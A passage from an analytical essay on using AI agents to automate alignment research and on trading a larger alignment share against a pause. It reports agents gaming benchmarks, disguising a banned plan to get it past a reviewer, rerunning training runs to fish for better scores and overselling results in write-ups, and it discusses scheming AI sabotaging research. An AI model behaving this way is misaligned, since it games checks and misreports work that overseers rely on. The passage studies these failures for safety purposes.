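| Making claims a source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
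| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

To check whether the agents had simply fitted the tests, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per fault from them. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, a tool that stages conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every fault. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimised for only one found methods that didn't generalise.

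### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, which cost about $130 in inference, plus training.

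This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't see results or revise their ideas, whereas the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. On deception, Anthropic reports that the six human proposals closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85 percent over several runs. But the agents did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

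People could revise their work in the same programme's earlier project on weak teachers, from April 2026. Anthropic had two researchers spend seven days improving four published methods, and they recovered 23 percent of the lost performance. Nine Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent. At eight hours a day and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid, the researchers' time would have cost about $17,000, compared with $18,000 for the agents and their compute. The agents therefore made about four times as much progress for similar spending, though the gains did not last in production.

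Chen and colleagues tried a more realistic case in August. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score on the ten faults combined. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72 percent.

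That is impressive for a weaker model working on a stronger one, but it doesn't mean that 60 hours of AI labour can replace Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audit covers only ten faults. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer may well do before release.

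### What additional attempts add

The best score rose steadily as each team tried more methods, but some of that rise may be luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues warn that their top scores have this bias, which is one reason they used Petri as a final test.

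A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

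Additional agents may also duplicate one another's work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used the same published technique. In a separate experiment on disguised harmful requests, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families. When a team's five agents each started from a different human idea, their methods were at first as varied as if they had been spread evenly across nearly four families. In the second half of the run, the figure was about 1.3 for every team. The human ideas didn't improve the final scores.

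Such duplication would lower the returns parameter *p*, but the results for the ten faults all come from teams of five, so they don't show how much a sixth or a fiftieth agent would add. A little evidence suggests that agents benefit from working together. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from about 23 to 17 percent, though they ran each version only once.

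The results were more worrying in two extra runs that required originality, where an agent could test a method only if another model judged it surprising enough. On sycophancy, this requirement raised the benchmark score by about 11 points, but the resulting model did worse in Petri than the one from the ordinary run. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed the same, but the model did much better in Petri. In both cases, the score the agents were optimising was a poor guide to which model was safer. A company that put many more agents on the same benchmarks might therefore get much better scores without making its models much safer.

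Compute does not limit this kind of work. At half an hour each, 1,601 attempts take about 800 chip-hours of training. The hypothetical developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents for alignment could do all of this training in about five minutes, since an H200 computes roughly as fast as an H100.

Harder faults would take far more compute to study. Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only when a model works as an agent for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. If one attempt took two days on 1,000 chips, 150 attempts at a single fault would use the developer's whole alignment allocation for a month. Alignment's share of compute would then matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

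### Agents on open-ended research

Agents have done worse at inventing capabilities methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

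GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after a correction for time. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up implied that it had. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models' write-ups oversold the results, so the researchers had to check everything.

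Newer models whose training data probably included the discovery also fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method, though its output did not mention this. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still difficult for models, but note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 write its own paper on it, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

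The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The human authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and then wrote long papers about negative results. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them the work wasn't good enough, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting over.

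More resources would probably not have helped much, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues expect that extra time would have produced a longer paper with the same flaws. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in just over two days but failed in much the same way. The work did improve on earlier trial runs when the model reasoned more. However, two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

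### Is alignment at a disadvantage?

The tasks in these studies were too different to show that AI is better at alignment research than at capabilities research. Chen and colleagues started with small models that had plenty of room for improvement, and the literature already contained methods that worked. Epoch AI's agents had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. They failed, even with nearly 40 times as much training compute as a typical team in the alignment study used on one fault.

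The agents' poor judgement is a problem for alignment too, because the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues chose are both close to alignment research. One was about how to measure and control a model's personality traits, partly because those traits affect whether it hacks its rewards. The other was about how to detect that a model has become less accurate on new data.

Agents have also succeeded at scored tasks in capabilities research. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. In both fields, the evidence is consistent with agents making fast progress when they can score each attempt and build on methods that already work, and struggling when they need a new idea or have to decide what counts as a good answer.

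Alignment research will still fall behind capabilities research if agents can speed up less of it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by the same team, points out that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, much as the human tasks do in Tadepalli's model. More AI labour would then do little to close the gap between alignment and capabilities.

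Nobody has measured how much agents can speed up each field. The answer also depends on how much of the open-ended work is necessary. If companies can improve AI a long way just by optimising scores, capabilities research will pull ahead of alignment research. The essay expresses doubt that this would produce explosive progress, but acknowledges that its writers are known sceptics of an intelligence explosion.

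### Carlsmith's account of how automation can fail

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith asks what could stop people from getting AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He expects any AI capable of taking over to be capable of such research too, so he thinks the main danger is that people will have capable AI but fail to get good work out of it, or get good work and do too little with it.

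One cause of failure is that people can't evaluate the research. Even an AI that isn't scheming might write what its reviewers want to hear, cheat on the test, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. How serious this is depends on how people check the work. Some alignment research has a number to improve, like the closed fraction. Much of it resembles ordinary experimental science, where people argue about what a result means but can run another experiment. The rest is conceptual, such as deciding which future dangers to prepare for or whether a safety argument is sound. People can only think and argue about these questions, and experts often still disagree.

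If the AI is scheming, it might secretly sabotage the research or deliberately withhold good ideas. Reviewers then need much higher standards than they would for honest mistakes. Human science offers little guidance, because large numbers of researchers have rarely tried to make it fail. Carlsmith considers it very dangerous to rely on scheming AI even temporarily. If people had no alternative, he would trust it most on work whose results they can check directly.

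The remaining cause is a lack of resources. A company may run out of time, or may not put enough compute, staff and attention into the research. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of excellent work to train AI on, and someone has to do the tedious work of building tools and training tasks for it. Carlsmith says he has no clever answer to these problems and that people have to invest the resources. Giving alignment a larger share of resources would directly reduce this shortage, but it would help with evaluation or scheming only if the company spent the extra resources on research into those problems.

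### Whether people can learn to evaluate the work

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about evaluation, partly because the standard is the best human work, which is much easier to judge than the ideas of a superintelligence. Companies also need AI to do good work in biology, business strategy and other areas without simple scores, so they have commercial reasons to improve evaluation.

His most important argument is that researchers can test evaluation methods on questions with known answers. For example, they could have two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge who doesn't know the answer, and see how often the judge chooses correctly. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find them. They could also train a model on moderately difficult physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, as evidence of how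 it would do on problems people can't grade. AI may soon do this kind of experimental work well, and could do a great deal of it. Better evaluation would let people use AI for conceptual research too.

The April project was an experiment of this kind, since it studied how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. It showed that agents can do such research quickly, and that a solution to a small version of the problem may not transfer to the real one.

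Kirgis and colleagues also found that the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, even though the agents couldn't fix them. This is encouraging because if AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, companies could use its verdicts as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may have been rejecting everything. They were also too generous, mostly giving weak rejections where the experts rejected the papers outright.

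The main objection is that capabilities research has inherently better feedback. Greenblatt raised it against Shah, who thought companies would have to learn to judge research that is hard to measure anyway. Carlsmith accepts much of it. Capabilities researchers have many more metrics to improve, and they can usually try again when an idea fails, while alignment researchers who wrongly believe a powerful model is safe may be unable to correct the mistake. Companies might also automate capabilities research first and learn to evaluate less measurable work only later, with more powerful models that are more likely to scheme.

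Alignment researchers can study every number inside a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. Their experiments also often need less compute than capabilities experiments, though this could change if the usual way of training models produces schemers. Researchers might then have to try many different ways of training a large model from scratch.

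The objection is strongest for conceptual work, which none of these experiments tested. Running experiments faster doesn't show whether people have thought of the right dangers. Experimental alignment research seems to differ from capabilities research only in degree, and companies can reduce the difference by building better tests.

### Which work could use a larger share now

Companies could already have agents do much more of the work to remove faults that benchmarks can measure. This work takes few resources on small models, so the extra resources should go to large models, longer tasks, and checking whether fixes survive further training. Somebody also has to keep supplying good benchmarks, because a benchmark becomes less useful as models get better at it. Chen and colleagues validated theirs extensively before using them.

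Carlsmith's experiments on evaluation and replications of other researchers' experiments could also use a lot of AI labour, because each has an answer to check against. Replication becomes more valuable when AIs exaggerate results in their write-ups.

Extra AI labour could do the engineering for projects that people design. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have many more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents that can build and run the experiments would let each person pursue several directions, but people would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

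Open-ended projects that agents run alone could not yet make good use of a much larger share of AI labour. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time to grade a paper in depth. If a company's agents wrote 100 such papers a week and each took an expert two days to review, the company would need 40 full-time reviewers, and on present evidence they would reject most of the papers.

Extra labour would probably also achieve little on faults that nobody has noticed or that occur too rarely to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to predict which new faults the next one will have, but agents can't optimise against a fault until someone has a test for it. The lack of tests is a more severe problem in conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher without major conceptual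 advances that they can't test. If he is right, putting a larger share of resources into experiments now could take them most of the way to AI that can help with the conceptual work. If he is wrong, people will have to make some of those advances themselves first.

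## Raising the share or buying more time

A developer can do more alignment research before its AI becomes dangerous by giving alignment a larger share of its AI labour, or by taking longer to reach that point. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* draws a similar distinction between safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of capability safely) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it).

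If a company pauses capabilities research and moves the freed labour to alignment, alignment's share rises to nearly 100 percent during the pause. Suppose a company has a constant amount of AI labour and would need three months to reach the next level of capability if it worked on nothing else. It could give half of the labour to alignment and arrive after six months, or it could put all of its labour into capabilities for three months and then into alignment for three. Alignment gets the same amount of labour either way, but in the second case a more capable model does the research. By comparison, a steady 5 percent share would delay the company by only about five days.

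### One extra quarter

AI labour grows during an intelligence explosion, so the timing of alignment research matters a great deal. Suppose a company's AI labour doubles every quarter for two years, from 1 unit in the first quarter to 128 in the eighth. The total is 255 units, just over half of it in the last quarter.

A steady 5 percent share gives alignment about 13 units of labour over the two years, the same as a 10 percent share in the last quarter and nothing before it. If the company then stops advancing capabilities for one extra quarter and puts all its labour into alignment, alignment gets another 128 units, about ten times as much. To get 128 units without the extra quarter, alignment would need half of the labour throughout the two years.

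A pause of the same length at the end of the first year would yield only 8 units. A late pause could yield more than 128 units, because new chips keep arriving. If compute triples every year, as OpenAI's power capacity roughly did in 2024 and 2025, the company can run about 30 percent more copies of the same model a quarter later, and the late pause would yield nearly 170 units.

Progress also depends on how quickly the returns to labour diminish. Suppose again that progress in each quarter is proportional to labour raised to the power *p*, so returns diminish faster when *p* is lower. The unit of progress changes with *p*, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

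| Alignment progress | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of labour for two years | 13 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| 10% of labour in the last quarter only | 13 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| All labour in one extra quarter | 128 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Steady share that matches the extra quarter | 50% | 10% | 0.8% |

With diminishing returns, the pause loses much of its advantage, because many researchers duplicate one another's work when a company does all its research at once. At *p* = 0.5, the extra quarter achieves only 40 percent more than two years at a steady 5 percent. At *p* = 0.3, it achieves less than those two years. In both cases, the burst of 10 percent in the last quarter is a poor substitute for steady work.

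This calculation probably undervalues the pause. Part of the growth in AI labour comes from models that think faster or better, and a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Alignment research also doesn't have to keep up with new capabilities while the pause lasts.

### What late effort can't replace

Experiments take calendar time no matter how many AI researchers are available. If one round of experiments takes a month, two years of steady work allow 24 rounds, each informed by the last, while a three-month pause allows three. The company can run many more experiments in each round of the pause, but it has to choose them before seeing the results of the others in that round.

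A pause helps more with thinking. Greenblatt assumed that the first AI fit for handoff would run at 40 times human speed, so it could do ten serial years of thinking in three months. In the step-by-step version of his estimate, that AI had done only 1.4 serial years of research when the next generation arrived. A three-month pause would raise this to more than 11 years, while doubling alignment's share would leave it at 1.4.

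People also need time to learn how to direct and check AI researchers. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to make a handoff safe. He sees little benefit in waiting for an AI that would work 500 times faster rather than 20 times faster, because human understanding would still be the slowest part. If a company neglects alignment until the pause, its staff may spend most of the pause learning what they could have learned earlier.

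Trust in the AI doing the work is the hardest thing to establish late. All 128 units of labour in the extra quarter come from the newest model, and if that model is scheming, running more copies of it doesn't help. Research on earlier and weaker models could give the company tests to apply to the new one before relying on it.

Waiting for problems to appear isn't enough either. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo warns that the worst failures may stay hidden until it is too late. The company would then see nothing to fix during the pause.

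But early research can't fully replace late research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a member of Kokotajlo's team, gives the example of a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety researchers would have spent it studying older systems, then thrown most of their results away.

### Plans A to D

In October 2025, Greenblatt set out how much time and effort might be available for reducing the risk from misaligned AI. He orders his plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. The last column, which is not his, applies the example above, assuming that AI labour stays at 128 units a quarter and that all of it goes to alignment for as long as the plan allows.

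| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety | How it would be used | Alignment labour in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Large investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff | About 5,100 units |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort | About 510 to 1,540 units |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months of its lead | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly rough handoff | About 85 to 380 units |
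| D | Nobody | Little or none | A small team inside the company uses limited compute | About 13 units, at a steady 5% |

In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort and the priority is to create more political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

These two figures don't isolate the effect of time, because a world that could agree to take ten years could probably also agree to fund a lot of alignment research and make companies act on the results. The example overstates the labour available for alignment in Plan A because capabilities research would continue slowly and take some of it, but also understates it because the number of chips would grow. Even if total labour stayed at 128 units a quarter and alignment got only 5 percent of it for ten years, alignment would have 256 units, as much as in a full pause of six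 months.

The share matters most in Plan D, because the safety team can't delay anything. Raising the team's share from 5 to 10 percent would add 13 units over the two years. Another month of pause would add 43 units, but a small team can't get one without the company's leaders. Based on how likely and how risky each plan is, Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to improve Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

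### The AI 2040 roadmap

The most detailed version of Plan A is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of *AI 2040*'s six authors, also wrote what they describe as a very rough draft of an alignment roadmap for the less favourable Plan C, in which a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months.

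The roadmap has four phases:

1. In the preparation phase, which has already begun, models are too weak to pose a major existential risk themselves and don't yet transform safety research. It ends roughly when AI makes AI research labour three times as productive.
2. Next, scheming becomes a serious concern, but AI also becomes very useful for safety work. The company tries to limit the danger while getting as much good work as it can from its models.
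3. The company then pauses and uses most of its lead to prepare for the handoff.
4. After the handoff, AI systems manage the development of their successors and use the remaining lead.

By default, the pause begins when the company has an AI capable enough for handoff, whether or not it is aligned. As in the example of the extra quarter, the reasoning is that the later the company pauses, the more its models speed up safety research and the more closely they resemble the systems people are worried about. Larsen is very uncertain how fast research would be by then, with an 80 percent interval of 5 to 100 times the speed without AI.

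Greenblatt and Larsen don't want the company to go much further before pausing. They expect people would have to slow down a smarter AI until they understood its research well enough to check it, so its extra ability would bring little more progress.

They would pause earlier in some cases. If the company has an unusually large lead, it can pause both before this point and when it gets there. An early slowdown may also take little away from the company's lead if security is bad and rivals advance mostly by stealing its models and methods, because those rivals would slow down too.

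The roadmap relies more on capability thresholds and months of lead than on the share of labour and compute that goes to alignment. For the first two phases, Greenblatt and Larsen propose how to divide effort among kinds of safety research, such as studying deliberately misaligned models and making AI better at safety work. They don't say how large a company's total safety budget should be. During the pause, alignment's share is close to 100 percent by design, although some of the work would make the AI better at hard conceptual research, which could also improve its capabilities.

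The roadmap also gives a reason to expect less from late labour than the example implies. In one of its estimates, the speedup of safety research labour is the speedup of AI research labour raised to the power 0.6, so when AI makes AI research labour 15 times as productive, safety labour is only about five times as productive. If alignment labour grew this much more slowly in the example, the extra quarter would provide seven times as much alignment labour as a steady 5 percent, instead of ten times as much.

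Some of the AI labour in the roadmap goes to buying more time. For instance, AI systems could develop ways to verify an international agreement, or demonstrate dangers that persuade a government to slow other companies down. Greenblatt expects AI systems to keep working to buy time after the handoff. A company can therefore use a larger safety share to lengthen its lead, but the labour used this way is not available for alignment research.

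Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a permanent 100 percent share, in which the leading company would stop improving its AI, put everything into safety, let rivals overtake it, and offer its methods to whoever built the next generation. This would show governments that the company was serious. But the rivals might not use the methods properly, and the company's chief executive would almost certainly refuse the plan.

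They don't expect a real company to behave as reasonably as the one in their plan. They guess that companies will pass the point where they should pause, then leave more and more decisions to AI because people can no longer keep up with events. Such a company would go through a handoff without having used its lead to prepare for it.

### The same ten years, used differently

Time helps alignment only if people use it for alignment. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* includes its author's estimates of the chance of a great future under three conditions:

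| Condition | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| No slowdown, as in Plan D | 20% |
| A ten-year slowdown that limits all AI compute and makes no exception for safety research | 50% |
| A ten-year slowdown carried out well, as in *AI 2040* | 95% |

The slowdown that doesn't favour safety adds 30 percentage points, and using the same ten years well adds another 45. These are one person's guesses about a plan they helped write, and a great future requires more than alignment. Even so, someone who strongly favours a slowdown expects more from how people use the time than from the time itself.

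The post gives three reasons why a well-run five-year slowdown could be better than a poorly run ten-year one. People could use capable AI to do much more safety research, study the kinds of models that matter, and use safer but less efficient designs. For example, countries could ban models that reason in internal numbers people can't read, and use more compute to reach the same ability with models that reason in words. The extra compute would make AI safer, but it wouldn't count toward a company's alignment share because it isn't used for alignment research.

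Kokotajlo thinks aligning superintelligence will probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure ten years would be enough. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only people did the research, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers working at 100 times human speed could solve the problem in a few years.

Over three years, that labour would come to 300 serial years and 300 billion years of work in total. Greenblatt's best guess in 2025 was that 20 serial years and 2 million years of work might remove most of the risk. The two estimates are compatible, because Kokotajlo was describing an amount that might be sufficient, not the minimum. But his total is 150,000 times Greenblatt's, while his serial time is only 15 times as long. If AI labour is as abundant as Kokotajlo imagines, a company could supply Greenblatt's total with a tiny share of it, and would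 mainly need time for the serial work.

### How time can run out

A company that wants to stay ahead can pause only for as long as its lead. In *AI 2027* the leading company is two months ahead of its main rival, so it couldn't pause for a whole quarter without being overtaken. A two-month pause at 128 units a quarter would still provide 85 units, but only if the company used its entire lead and knew how long it was. A company usually can't see how far its rivals have got, and if it thinks they are closer than they are, it will resume too early.

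Greenblatt adds that nobody will know how much time the AI systems need after the handoff, so he expects the company to have to guess how much of its lead to use beforehand. If it uses too much, even a well-aligned AI may have to rush its work on its successors, and if it uses too little, it may hand over to an AI that isn't fit for the job.

An agreement between governments could provide far more time, but it might not last. One *AI 2040* co-author puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or badly degrades within ten years at about 50 percent. If the risk is the same every year, that is nearly 7 percent a year and 19 percent over three years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement, or threatening to, at around 20 percent, even though such a project might have only about half a percent of the world's compute.

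A failed slowdown could leave the world with less time than if nobody had slowed down. In *AI 2040*, countries restrict software progress but keep building chips, partly so that they have enough compute for safer but less efficient models. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

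Alignment would have far more AI labour in those two weeks than it would have had in 2030, even at the same share. But people would have only two weeks to judge the results. The research done during the slowdown would have to be nearly complete, because there would be little time to add to it.

The scenario's solution is to place new American data centres within China's reach, and Chinese ones within America's, so that either country could have them destroyed if the other broke the agreement. Forethought doubts that a government would do this. If the United States cheated, China would have to accept losing its own data centres to destroy the American ones, and might prefer to race. Forethought would start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, because adding chips later would be easier than persuading countries to destroy ones they already had.

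How much this danger counts against a slowdown depends on how bad the alternative is. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly end in catastrophe, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk was only 10 percent, a failed slowdown that left the world with a huge stock of chips could be a disaster. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan because it thinks people will have to slow AI down at some point.

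Limits on compute might also fail for technical reasons. One critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* argued that researchers who remain free to publish might discover a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant thought that restricting the supply of chips could buy 15 to 30 years even if research on algorithms continued. They disagree about how much future progress will depend on large amounts of compute, which affects how well a plan to limit compute would work.

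Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. A company that neglects alignment now because governments may later provide an extra decade for it is therefore relying on something unlikely.

### Why a larger share may not be enough

A larger share of AI labour and compute mostly adds parallel work. It gives alignment little extra time for serial research unless the share is very large, and it adds no people to check the results.

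Kokotajlo expects that companies will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. An alignment team with a generous budget can discover that a design is unsafe, but if the rest of the company keeps building on that design, the discovery informs people about the danger without reducing it. Acting on the discovery takes time, even when the fix is known.

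Some safety measures also slow AI development directly. Kokotajlo compares them to seat belts and airbags, without which a car would be cheaper but less safe. If a safer model needs more compute to reach the same ability, its training run takes longer unless the company has spare chips. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

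Companies will face the most pressure to cut alignment's share when that share is most valuable. In the last quarter of the example, 10 percent of the labour is 12.8 units, more than the whole company had in the first three quarters combined. A manager under pressure from a rival could move a few percentage points to capabilities without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI refused requests for chips from its Superalignment team, and the public learned of this only after the team had ended. A company that promised to redirect AI labour to alignment later would face the same pressure.

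A pause is easier to see and verify, because the company stops training more capable models and may delay releases. But this also makes it easier to oppose, since investors and officials can count how much of the company's lead is lost each week. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the decision to stop using the company's best model passes by only two votes.

### Which to buy first

We can compare the two options by making each delay the company by the same amount. Suppose the company in the example would take two years with a 3 percent alignment share, and its AI labour depends on how capable its models have become. It could raise the share to 20 percent from the start, which slows capabilities research and so lengthens every stage. Or it could keep the share at 3 percent and pause fully at the end for as long as the higher share would have delayed it.

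| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5.1 months | 2.4 months | 1.4 months |
| Extra alignment progress from the higher share | 54 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Extra alignment progress from the pause | 218 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If twice as much labour makes twice as much progress, the pause is four times as productive as the higher share. If returns diminish strongly, the higher share is better, because it spreads the work over two years. At *p* = 0.5 the two options are close, and the choice depends mostly on things the calculation leaves out. Faster models and the chance to study the most capable one favour the pause, while slow experiments, staff who need training and doubts about the newest model favour the higher share.

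Raising the share is also the safer choice when rivals are close, because a company can do it today without an agreement. It is most useful for work that many AI researchers can do in parallel and that a test can check, and for building the tests. Greenblatt and Larsen expect building good tests to be a substantial part of the difficulty, possibly most of it. If a company waits until the pause to build them, the pause may be too short.

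More time helps more than a larger share for alignment when the company already has more AI research than its people can check, when the remaining work has to be done in sequence, or when the company has found a fault that requires it to restart a training run. These conditions are most likely near the handoff. If a company already gives alignment half of its labour, raising the share further would also help mostly through the delay it causes, so the company might as well plan a pause and choose when to take it.

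A limit on research compute can raise alignment's share somewhat and buy some time. Kokotajlo has suggested requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and development. The invented developer, with a million units of compute, would have to cut research from 500,000 units to 200,000. If it kept the 10,000 units it gives to alignment, alignment's share of research compute would rise from 2 to 5 percent. Capabilities research would fall from 490,000 units to 190,000. At *p* = 0.5, work that used to take a year would take about 19 months.

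The extra seven months would help alignment only if the developer protected those 10,000 units. If the developer cut alignment in proportion to everything else, alignment would have 4,000 units, still a 2 percent share. Alignment researchers would have more time for serial work and for people to check results, but less compute for experiments. A government that imposed such a limit would also need to set a minimum for alignment, or exempt safety research in a way it could verify.
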